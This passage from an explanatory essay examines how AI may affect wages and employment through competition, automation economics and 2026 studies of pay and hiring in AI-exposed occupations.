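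Competition for workers protects them best when many employers want a skill that few people have and changing jobs is easy. It protects them much less when other employers are far away or when many people could do the job. It also works badly if applicants can't tell what a job is like. A warehouse operator can advertise its hourly wage but say little about the pace of work, just as a hosier could hide how he made his stockings.

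A firm may also face strong competition for customers and very little for workers. For example, a call centre in a small town may compete for contracts with call centres all over the world but be the only large employer nearby. Its customers push it to cut costs, and its staff have few other jobs to move to. A software company in a large city may face just as much competition for customers but lose its programmers within weeks if it treats them badly.

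### When the employers disappear

Firms compete for workers only if they still want to hire people. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models an economy in which people and AI agents join competing firms. In the model, a firm's output depends on its members' skills and on how well they coordinate. The need to coordinate limits a firm's size, because people in larger teams spend more time keeping one another informed.

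The first example has six programmers and no AI. Buyers want far more than the six can produce, so firms compete to hire them until no profit is left, and each programmer earns 1.49. Someone who doesn't work gets only 0.25. When six writers join the economy, programmers and writers form mixed firms that are much more productive. Firms still have to compete for programmers, so each programmer's pay rises to 4.13, even though they are no better at programming than before.

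AI differs from these programmers because a firm can run as many copies as it wants to pay for. Where AI can do the same work, human skill is no longer as scarce. Imas and colleagues find that employment changes gradually when firms replace some of their workers with AI, but can change suddenly when firms made up of AI agents drive firms that employ people out of the market.

They divide the effect on wages into two parts. The first is how AI changes the value of people within existing firms. The second comes from firms changing their size and their mix of people and AI, and it can reverse the first. A programmer could therefore become more productive with AI and still be paid less because the firms that made good use of programmers had shrunk or closed.

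In the programmers' example, a programmer with no employer could earn about 1.09 by working alone, as long as prices stayed the same. If AI firms had pushed the price too low for that, the programmer would be left with 0.25, about 83 percent less than the original 1.49. Pay would fall this far because no firm would be bidding for programmers any more, even though they were as skilled as before.

Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. The sudden change depends on AI agents coordinating much better than people do, and in their October 2026 paper they describe current agents as fairly poor at coordinating. Until that changes, teams of people with different strengths can outperform AI that is better than the average person, so firms have reason to keep competing for those people. People who coordinate others well may benefit most. In the model, two coordinators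 who are weak at both programming and writing each earn 2.41 in a firm but 0.70 alone.

### Firms that profit from good jobs

Some firms do well by treating workers better than their competitors do. Zeynep Ton, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, described several in *The Good Jobs Strategy* (2014), including the warehouse retailer Costco, the American convenience-store chain QuikTrip and the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona. They compete on price in industries known for bad jobs, yet they offer better pay and more stable schedules than most rivals.

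Ton argues that higher pay alone would not work. These companies also organise work so that each hour is worth more. They offer fewer products, so staff have less to stock and more time to learn about each one. They standardise routine tasks but let staff make decisions, such as how to deal with a customer's complaint. They train people to do several jobs, so someone can move from the shelves to the till when a queue forms. They schedule slightly more staff than they expect to need, so people have time to fix problems.

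Many retailers cut staff when sales fall, which leaves the remaining workers too little time to restock shelves or help customers. Sales then fall further, which seems to justify another cut. In a study of a large retailer's stores, Ton found that stores with more staff tended to be more profitable because they carried out routine tasks better. An understaffed retailer could raise its profit by improving jobs even if no competitor did the same, so bad jobs in that industry would not result from firms having to match each other's cost cuts.

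In the newspaper example, good jobs cost $10 per subscriber and degraded jobs cost $8. Ton's work suggests the real gap in cost may be smaller, because bad jobs lead to mistakes and high staff turnover that managers don't count when they decide to cut labour costs. If those hidden costs came to more than $2 per subscriber, the newspaper with good jobs would outcompete its rival even if readers saw no difference in quality.

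Ton chose successful companies as her examples, and others may have tried something similar and failed. Costco also has many well-off customers and charges them a membership fee, which a small grocer could not easily copy. If good jobs are so profitable, more retailers might be expected to offer them. Ton's explanation for why they don't is that the changes work only in combination. A company that raises pay first and reorganises the work later may lose money for some time, and managers who have to meet quarterly targets may not be able to wait.

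Ton has also written about call centres at Quest Diagnostics, an American medical-testing company, where managers raised pay and gave staff more power to solve problems, and turnover fell. Klarna recruited freelancers for similar work, so call centres apparently have more than one way to offer customers good human service.

AI could make Ton's strategy more or less profitable. Software that predicts how many customers will come on a Saturday can help a shop give employees stable schedules, and a tool that finds missing stock can leave them more time to help customers. But if a phone app let new hires do the work of experienced staff on their first day, a retailer like QuikTrip would gain less from keeping employees for years.

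## When productivity gains raise pay instead

When firms use AI to cut costs, competition pushes them to cut prices too. Customers then buy more, or spend what they save on something else, and either way someone has to do the extra work. So the competition that makes firms match each other's cost cuts also helps create demand for workers. This is the first argument against Premise 5, the claim that growing demand, competition for workers, and legal or negotiated rules do not fully make up for the harm.

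### How cheaper products create work

Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a job, of which $80 pays for labour and $20 covers everything else. An AI tool halves the labour each job needs. If the tool costs nothing and competition forces the agency to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 40 percent, to $60.

The effect on translators' hours depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, total hours change to this fraction of their old level:

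0.5 × 0.6^(−ε)

The 0.5 is the labour each job now needs, and the rest is the growth in the number of jobs when the price falls to 0.6 of its previous level.

| Elasticity | Jobs sold, compared with before | Hours of work, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129% | 65% |
| 1 | 167% | 83% |
| 1.36 | 200% | 100% |
| 2 | 278% | 139% |

Translators therefore work more hours in total only if the elasticity is above about 1.36. The threshold rises if labour is a smaller part of the cost, because halving labour then lowers the price by less. If labour were 30 percent of the cost, the elasticity would have to be above 4.3.

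Other workers may gain hours when translators lose them. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers who used to spend $100 on translation now spend about $77 and have $23 left. Spending on translators' labour falls from $80 to $52. If the customers spend the $23 on other things that are also 80 percent labour, about $18 goes to other workers, which replaces almost two thirds of the loss. Less is replaced if layoffs have left customers with less to spend.

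More hours do not guarantee higher pay. If the tool also lets less expert people translate, newcomers may do the extra work at a lower wage, as happened with inventory clerks.

### Displacement, productivity and so-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, split the effect of automation on the demand for labour into two parts:

effect on labour demand = productivity effect + displacement effect

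When machines take over tasks, people lose that work and the labour share, which is the fraction of an industry's output value paid to workers, falls. This is the displacement effect. Cheaper production also increases output, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. Total pay is the value of the industry's output multiplied by the labour share, so it rises only if that value grows enough to more than offset the smaller share.

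At the translation agency, workers receive $80 of every $100 in sales before AI and $40 of every $60 afterwards, so the labour share falls from 80 to 67 percent. If sales stayed at $100, total pay would fall to $67. At an elasticity of 2, sales grow to $167 and total pay rises to $111.

The productivity effect depends on how much money automation saves. So-so automation is bad for workers because it displaces as many of them as a much better machine would, but it hardly lowers prices. The example shows this if the AI tool is no longer free:

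| Cost of AI per job | New price | Hours at elasticity 2 | Elasticity needed to keep hours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | 139% | 1.36 |
| $20 | $80 | 78% | 3.1 |
| $36 | $96 | 54% | 17 |

In all three cases AI does half of the translators' work. Even at $36, the tool saves the agency $4 a job, so the agency has a reason to buy it. But hardly any product would sell enough more after a 4 percent price cut to restore the lost hours. A firm that faces little competition could cause the same harm with a free tool by keeping its own price at $100.

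In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as a likely example of so-so automation, because it replaced people but was generally poor. The large savings Klarna reported suggest that some of it has improved since then.

Automation is more likely to raise labour demand where workers are scarce and well paid, because firms save more by using it. A machine that costs $18 for each hour of labour it replaces saves $2 if the worker earns $20 an hour, and $22 if the worker earns $40. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this may explain why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing quickly, than in the United States. But if pay is high because workers earn rents, meaning more than they could earn elsewhere, the firm's saving is larger than the gain to the economy.

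New tasks also create demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They used American industry data to estimate how each effect changed total pay per head of population.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Contribution of productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Contribution of displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
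| Contribution of new tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |

For four decades after the Second World War, new tasks made up for nearly all the work that machines took over, and pay grew with productivity. After 1987, displacement sped up while productivity growth and the creation of new tasks slowed. This pattern is consistent with a lot of so-so automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement indirectly, from falls in an industry's labour share that changes in the prices of labour and capital could not explain. They also assumed competitive markets. If employers had gained power over their workers, that would also have lowered the labour share, and the method would have wrongly counted the fall as automation.

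### Why the average wage should rise

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, argue that new technology is likely to raise the average wage whatever form it takes. They rely on three main assumptions:

- Doubling all inputs doubles output.
- The interest rate stays constant.
- Markets for products, labour and other inputs are perfectly competitive.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 30 goes to capital and 70 to wages. A new technology raises output to 110 from the same people and machines. If owners of capital kept any of the extra 10, machines would earn more than the going rate, and investors would build more of them until the return fell back to that rate. Capital therefore still receives 30, and wages rise to 80. Firms may add more machines later, but each earns only what it adds to output, so its return does not come out of wages.

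Labour gains because nobody can manufacture more workers in the way that they can manufacture more machines. With only one kind of worker and one kind of good, this means that wages must rise. With many kinds, Caselli and Manning prove three results:

- The average real wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show that they have become cheaper.
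- At least one type of worker must gain, even if that condition fails.
- Every type of worker gains if people can move freely between occupations, because pay in all of them then rises together.

Caselli and Manning acknowledge that the average wage can rise while most workers lose. They point out that a government could tax the winners and compensate everyone else, but their model cannot show whether it would do so.

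They compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after it has fully adjusted, and leave out the transition. Mid-career workers cannot easily change occupation, and the hand-loom weavers show how long the transition can last.

The result also depends on labour remaining the scarce input. If robots required a rare mineral, the owners of the mines could take the gains. If machines could replace people in every task, firms could in effect manufacture workers, and both wages and prices in the model would fall to zero. Caselli and Manning describe this as an economy of total abundance, but they say their model is poorly suited to studying it.

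For the argument about job quality, perfect competition is the most important assumption. It leaves out monopsony power, which Manning's account in the first section describes. A constant amount of that power might not change the conclusion. Caselli and Manning show that wages can still rise when firms charge customers more than their costs, provided technology does not widen the gap, and similar reasoning applies to employers who underpay. But if AI itself gives employers more power, as premise 3 claims, and they start to pay workers 15 percent less than their work adds, wages in the example would be 68 instead of 80, slightly lower than before the new technology.

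### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling labour share sounds like bad news for workers, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that it has probably raised wages. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour:

w = λ × (Y/L)

According to official figures, the American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. If nothing else had changed, this would have cut the average wage by 14 percent. But if the automation behind the fall raised output per hour by more than 16 percent, the average wage still rose.

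Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, more automation raises wages even though it lowers the labour share. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all 12 industrialised countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share would raise wages by about 2.4 percent, and the actual decline accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019.

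The theorem does not determine which labour share is best, so the optimistic conclusion comes from the estimates, which depend heavily on the formula behind them. In the formula's simplest version, output per hour is A × k^(1 − λ), where A is overall productivity, k is capital per hour of work and λ is the labour share. If A is fixed, a lower labour share raises output per hour when k is greater than 1 and reduces it when k is less than 1. But for $200 of capital per hour, k is 200 when measured in dollars and 0.2 when measured in thousands of dollars. A real effect on wages cannot depend on the choice of unit, so the 2.4 percent figure deserves caution.

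Autor and Kausik also state that the result fails if the labour share is falling because firms have gained market power or are extracting rents. Wages would then fall directly, with no rise in output to make up for it. Their result is therefore compatible with premise 3, that AI can lower pay in this way. It shows only that a fall in the labour share doesn't by itself prove that workers have become poorer.

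Like Caselli and Manning, they study average wages and leave out how long individual workers take to adjust. They do note that if workers own little capital, a falling labour share further concentrates wealth and political power even while wages rise. They mention Norway as a better example, because it invests its oil revenue in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens.

### Should workers want AI to be much better than they are?

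AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) extends the idea of so-so automation, arguing that if AI is going to take over a task, workers should hope it does the task far better and more cheaply than they can. A slightly better machine replaces workers without lowering prices much, whereas a vastly better one makes its product almost free, so people spend most of their money on whatever still needs human work.

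Farming is the main example of productivity gains raising pay. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers were in agriculture, and now fewer than 2 percent are. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and workers still receive around two thirds of national income. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and retailing, which still need a lot of labour. Computers also do a great deal of work, but business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP.

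Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. Spending shifts towards things that have not become cheaper to produce, such as restaurant meals and nursing care.

Farm workers' descendants did well because of new factory jobs as well as cheap food. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the labour share in American agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870 as farms adopted machinery. But workers could move into industry, where the labour share rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890 as factories created new kinds of jobs. Without those jobs, harvesting machines might have left many people much worse off.

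The AI Frontiers essay accepts that timing and alternative jobs matter. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Areas with more alternative employment had few or no riots. According to the essay, if machines could do everything, their owners would receive nearly all income, and how to share it would have to be decided politically.

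Its main conclusion depends on important tasks remaining for people and on displaced workers being able to move into them. It barely covers employers' power to set wages. If thousands of former office workers apply for care jobs in a town with one large care provider, demand for care could rise without pay improving much.

The essay also predicts that labour's share of income will rise if AI becomes extremely cheap, while Autor and Kausik expect wages to rise as that share falls. The outcome depends on whether AI keeps doing the same tasks more cheaply or continues to spread to new ones. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the spread to new tasks outweighs Baumol's effect, so capital's share grows.

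*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a model of the American economy in 2030. In the model, wages hold steady in some industries and rise in others as long as growth is no more than about twice the normal rate. If growth exceeds all historical records, society as a whole is much richer, but knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer because better AI takes over more of their work.

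### The last tasks left to people

A bottleneck is a task that limits how much a firm or an economy can produce, however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose an investigative story takes nine hours of reading documents and one hour of persuading an official to talk. At $40 an hour, the reporter costs $400, so a newspaper that could earn only $200 from the story would not commission it. If AI reads the documents for $5, the newspaper can publish the story and pay the reporter up to $195 for the remaining hour without losing money.

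The reporter's actual pay depends on how many people can do that hour's work. If only a few reporters can get officials to talk, and newspapers compete for them, pay could rise close to $195. If almost anyone can do it, pay will stay near what those people could earn elsewhere. Being a bottleneck makes a task more valuable, but workers need scarce expertise or a strong bargaining position to share in that value.

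Demand must also be high enough to fill workers' days. In an essay for EIG, Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. At the translation agency, cutting labour per job by 90 percent would lower the price to $28, again ignoring the cost of AI. Translators' hours would hold steady only if the agency sold ten times as many jobs, which requires an elasticity of about 1.8. At an elasticity of 0.5, hours would fall to 19 percent of their old level.

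Gans adds that when full automation becomes believable, a worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves. In the earlier bargaining formula, a worker produced 100, could earn 40 elsewhere and received half of the gain from working together, for a wage of 70. If AI raises the worker's output to 140, the wage rises to 90. But if AI could also earn the firm 40 without the worker, the wage falls back to 70 and the firm keeps the whole increase in output.

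*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens if AI eventually becomes able to do every task and computing power keeps growing. Any bottleneck task that still needed people would hold back growth, so there would be a strong incentive to automate it. Until then, people with the necessary skill can earn a large premium. When AI can do the last task that needed their skill, the premium disappears and their wage falls to the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If the persuasive reporter earns $195 an hour and AI could do the same work for $30, the reporter's pay falls to $30.

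If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks. But if computing power is plentiful and firms lack only a better algorithm, the wage for a skill can drop as soon as someone finds one.

Restrepo still concludes that workers' total pay ends up at least as high as before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could otherwise leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But labour's share of income falls towards zero, because computing power grows without limit while the value of human work does not. The result applies only to total pay, so people whose skills are newly automated can lose heavily. It also assumes competitive markets, and it weakens if the AI economy pushes up the price of land or energy that a separate zone would need.

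Restrepo suggests that people might keep some work that isn't a bottleneck, such as hospitality and live performance, because growth doesn't depend on it and automating it would use too much computing power. Pay for this work could not keep rising with the economy, however, because automation would eventually become worthwhile. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour also persists even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

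### Collaboration and automation in late 2026

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted that in most cases AI "will prove more effective at collaboration than at automation". They argued that AI must be much more reliable to replace an expert than to advise one. They gave two examples of what could go wrong: a spreadsheet that invents numbers and an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations. If they are right, people will keep many of the bottleneck tasks.

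Later evidence supports part of this prediction. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs and says the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Companies that only wanted to remove people would have less reason to redesign the remaining jobs. But the companies had also reduced hiring, which is a less visible way to replace workers.

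*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example. It reports that by August, interactive AI agents, which carry out tasks for staff, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge and carrying out the work. Junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring.

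At Anthropic, collaboration and automation happened together. Agents took over much of the hands-on work, and people decided what to ask for and which results to trust. The prediction therefore holds up better for experienced staff than for beginners, who often do the tasks that agents can now do. The argument from unreliability is also weaker than it looks, because a firm can tolerate an agent's mistakes if a few people, or other software, catch most of them.

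This evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the tools, the 58 companies are its customers, and an AI company is not a typical employer. Neither study compares AI doing a task alone with a person using AI to do the same task, which would be the fairest test of the prediction.

Attention is also a bottleneck that firms have good reasons to remove. If agents produced twice as much, those non-technical employees would need the whole week to read all the output. An employer could hire more people with good judgment, which would probably raise pay for such people, or invest in AI that checks other AI.

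## What pay and employment data show so far

If firms are using AI to make work cheaper, pay in the jobs where people use AI most should be falling behind pay in other jobs. Several groups of economists looked for such a gap in 2026, mostly in American data, and got conflicting results. Even a clear gap would not by itself show that competition is pushing firms to lower pay.

### Apollo's estimate

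One much-discussed estimate comes from the investment firm Apollo. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if, according to an index from Anthropic, people had been doing at least half of its tasks with Claude, with important tasks counting for more. They then calculated how much average pay, adjusted for inflation, had changed since the start of 2023, the first full year in which people could use ChatGPT. Their estimate is the gap, in percentage points, between the change in the highly exposed occupations and the change in the others.

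Edlich and Slok found a gap of 6.7 points. It was 10.7 points in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and small enough to be due to chance in the highest-paid quarter. They found no detectable effect on the number of jobs. They calculate that 5.8 million highly exposed workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. They suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff, which would fit premise 3.

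Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) offers a plausible reason why AI could lower pay. Executives have talked so much about replacing people that workers may be afraid to ask for a raise or risk changing jobs. Slok's *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026) cites an August survey by the New York Fed in which 34 percent of service firms using AI were retraining staff and only 4 percent reported layoffs. The small share of firms reporting layoffs doesn't show whether AI has lowered pay or had no effect on it.

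### Problems with the estimate

Only 11 of the 321 occupations were classified as highly exposed, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers and financial analysts. Edlich and Slok divide occupations into four pay groups, with an average of fewer than three of the 11 in each, so one unusual occupation could change a group's result a lot.

The estimate also depends heavily on the cutoff for counting an occupation as highly exposed. If the cutoff is 40 percent of its tasks instead of 50, the pay gap is 1.9 points. At 60 percent it is 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. If AI were lowering pay, the seven occupations that meet the strictest cutoff should show at least as large a gap as the full 11.

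One possible explanation is that the other four occupations account for the result. Another is that the main estimate uses the exposure score instead of the cut-off, as the paper's formula suggests. That would also explain how the paper gives an estimate for blue-collar jobs when none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. The 6.7 points would then be the gap between an occupation with no AI use and one where people use AI for every task. The gap for the 11 occupations would be about 3 points.

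Edlich and Slok also list the change in each occupation's real pay from 2022 to 2024. Pay rose in four of the 11 occupations and fell in seven. On average, it fell by 0.9 percent in the 11, while it rose by 0.4 percent in the other 310, a gap of 1.3 points. Weighted by number of workers, average pay in the 11 rose by 0.8 percent, because customer service representatives make up almost half of these workers and their pay rose by 2.6 percent. A true gap of 6.7 points would therefore require a very sharp fall in 2025, or would have to come largely from changes before 2022, when ChatGPT had not yet been released.

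The pay figures come from an official survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, connects the debate about AI and wage growth to how this survey should be used. The OEWS is better for comparing occupations in one year than for following them over time. Each year's figures combine answers that employers gave over three years, so a sudden change in pay shows up slowly. The government also changes how it classifies occupations. For example, database architects and software testers, two of the 11, became separate occupations only in its 2018 revision. A researcher who doesn't adjust for such changes may mistake them for changes in pay.

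The pandemic also makes it harder to isolate AI's effect on pay. Technology companies hired very quickly in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back, which would have slowed programmers' pay growth even without AI. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that this period may have distorted their results.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute also objects that Apollo's sample is too small to be convincing, though he thinks AI may well reduce demand for some workers and put pressure on their pay, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report on a CNBC story. The gap could also come partly from faster pay growth in other jobs. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies can spend the savings on other things, which raises demand for other workers. If pay in exposed jobs grew by 2 percent with or without AI, while AI raised growth in other jobs from 2 to 5 percent, there would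 be a 3-point gap even though the exposed workers had lost nothing. Axios gives the example of electricians and construction workers, whose pay may be rising because companies need them to build data centres.

Acemoglu told CNBC that there was still no convincing evidence that AI had significantly affected pay in any industry or group. Many occupations had not yet adopted specialised AI tools. But he saw growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs, and he expected AI to eventually affect American workers more by lowering pay than by reducing the number of jobs. The United States has a weak safety net, so people who lose a job often have to accept a worse one.

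### Lower offers to junior staff

A stronger study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), also found that pay was falling behind. It looked only at industries with much office work, such as finance, information and professional services. It compared occupations within the same industry or firm, so higher pay for electricians is unlikely to explain the results. It also adjusted the official survey for changes in classification and accounted for how easily people could do each job from home.

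Azar and colleagues compared an occupation with high exposure to AI (the 90th percentile) with one with low exposure (the 10th). By 2025, pay in the more exposed occupation had fallen behind by 4.9 percent in the official survey. By 2026, the gap was 8.7 percent in job advertisements and 10.8 percent in starting pay. The gap was about 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level positions, with no clear gap for senior positions. Junior staff over 40 fell behind too, not just young workers. Like Apollo's researchers, Azar and colleagues found no clear effect on the total number of jobs.

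They also found that exposed workers changed jobs less. Before ChatGPT, about 9.7 percent of workers moved directly to another job each year. Greater exposure reduced this rate by 2.8 percentage points but did not make people more likely to leave work altogether. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, similarly found larger falls in job-finding and job-switching among workers with high AI exposure and adoption.

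Workers who can't easily find another job have less reason to leave when pay is low. Azar and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent rise in advertised pay reduces departures by 2.27 percent on average. After ChatGPT's release, this effect weakened for workers highly exposed to AI but changed little for others, which suggests that employers gained monopsony power over the exposed group.

A standard approximation shows how this could affect pay. If s is the percentage fall in departures when pay rises by 1 percent, pay as a share of what a worker's output is worth is:

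2s/(1 + 2s)

When s is 2.27, workers receive 82 percent of what their output is worth. If s fell to 1.8, they would receive 78 percent, so their pay would fall by almost 5 percent even if they were just as productive.

This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 3, but it has weaknesses. The exposure measure reflects what AI could do in each occupation, not how much anyone uses it. The starting-pay figures are partly estimates that a data company makes by combining advertisements, salary websites and other sources. Comparing jobs within a firm removes the effects of shocks to the whole firm, but a slump in demand for programmers could still lower their pay relative to that of the firm's security guards.

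### Fewer jobs for beginners

Payroll records show a different pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

Researchers divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in other jobs (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring, as those in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them.

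The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them. Employment was steady or rising, especially for older workers, in occupations where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

Pay differed much less. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. Among young people starting new jobs, starting pay was not clearly related to exposure. But the records leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and shares, so the figures would not change if a bank halved its analysts' bonuses. Such payments can make up a large part of pay in highly exposed jobs.

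Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the fall in young people's employment. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the pandemic boom in exposed occupations can account for 13 of those points, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

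Two other comparisons give smaller effects. The fall in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Education may have been a separate cause, or AI may be especially good at replacing what people learn at college. By 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 2.2 points in a national survey, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data.

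*What is really happening to jobs?*, an August 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), adds that interest rates began to rise several months before ChatGPT appeared. Early AI models could do little, so they are an unlikely cause of a hiring slump in 2022. With controls for other causes, the fall in young people's employment becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was much better and more firms used it. SIEPR concludes that AI may be part of why graduates face a difficult job market, but that its effect on total employment is probably small. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

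The payroll results fit poorly with premise 2, that firms use AI to replace experts with cheaper beginners. If many firms were doing this, they should have hired more beginners in jobs exposed to AI, but they hired fewer. Beginners may still have lost bargaining power because they have fewer openings to apply for.

### Danish workers who use AI

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Denmark, using data that linked workers' use of AI to their employers. According to SIEPR, they found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This evidence is useful because it is based on actual use of AI rather than a guess about which jobs AI might affect.

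Unions negotiate pay for most workers in Denmark, so the result may not apply to the United States. AI may have little effect on pay anywhere, or Danish institutions may have prevented a loss that American workers would have suffered. Results from one country are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Higher advertised pay

Figures from the job site Indeed point in the opposite direction from Apollo's. From 2021 to 2026, advertised pay rose by 46 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 25 percent in the least exposed, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). These figures are not adjusted for inflation. InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* also found that advertised pay in Indiana rose faster in exposed jobs.

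The pay advantage shrinks as the comparison becomes more careful. After adjusting for changes in the types of jobs on offer, Indeed's researchers found that pay in exposed jobs was 5.7 percent higher after ChatGPT than it would otherwise have been. When they followed the same job titles over time, the figure was 4.7 percent. When they also accounted for the experience each job required, it fell to 2.4 percent, which could be due to chance.

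Comparisons of average advertised pay need to account for experience, because employers have been posting a smaller share of entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. Suppose a company advertises 50 junior jobs at $50,000 and 50 senior jobs at $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If it then cuts the junior jobs it advertises to 25, the average rises to about $83,000, even though the company hasn't raised the pay it offers for any job.

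Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Big Picture* reports that advertised pay across all jobs rose by 2.4 percent in the year to June 2026, more slowly than prices, so higher advertised pay doesn't mean that workers can buy more.

### Why the results differ

| Source | Type of pay | Pay in exposed jobs | Employment in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edlich and Slok | Average pay in each occupation | 6.7 points behind | No clear effect |
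| Azar and colleagues | Survey, advertised and starting pay | 4.9 to 10.8 percent behind | No clear effect |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay in payroll records | Little difference | 19 percent shortfall at ages 22–25 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers' earnings | No effect yet | No effect yet |
| Indeed, in Tech Times UK | Advertised pay | 2.4 to 5.7 percent ahead | Smaller share of entry-level advertisements |

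Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since pay offers to new hires usually fall before existing workers' pay. If a fifth of an occupation's workers are new each year and they receive 10 percent less than before, average pay falls by only 2 percent in the first year. This could explain why Azar and colleagues found a larger gap in starting pay than in the official survey, but not why the payroll study found no clear gap among young new hires. There is good reason to give payroll records more weight than estimated starting pay because they show what firms paid, but their sample has too few small firms.

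Advertised pay can also differ from what people receive. An employer may advertise a range but offer most applicants the bottom of it, or raise its offer to persuade a strong candidate. Azar and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm, while Indeed's basic figures compare software developers with nurses and cleaners. Many things besides AI have changed the relative pay of those groups since 2021.

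It also matters whether a study measures workers' exposure to AI or their actual use of it. AI might be able to do half of an accountant's tasks, but the accountant's firm may not have bought it. A survey cited by Edlich and Slok found that existing exposure measures explain only about half of the differences in AI adoption between workers. Measuring use directly creates another problem, because people who use AI already differ from those who don't. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey in which workers who embraced AI earned $81,526 on average, compared with $65,645 for those who resisted it. This is probably because managers and other high earners are more likely to adopt AI, so the gap does not show that using AI raises pay.

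Average pay also changes when the mix of people with jobs changes. The CNBC story describes layoffs in well-paid technology and professional work while hotels, restaurants and healthcare employers added staff. This lowers average pay across the economy even if nobody takes a pay cut. Within an AI-exposed occupation, hiring fewer beginners raises average pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking separately at new hires and people who stayed in their jobs.

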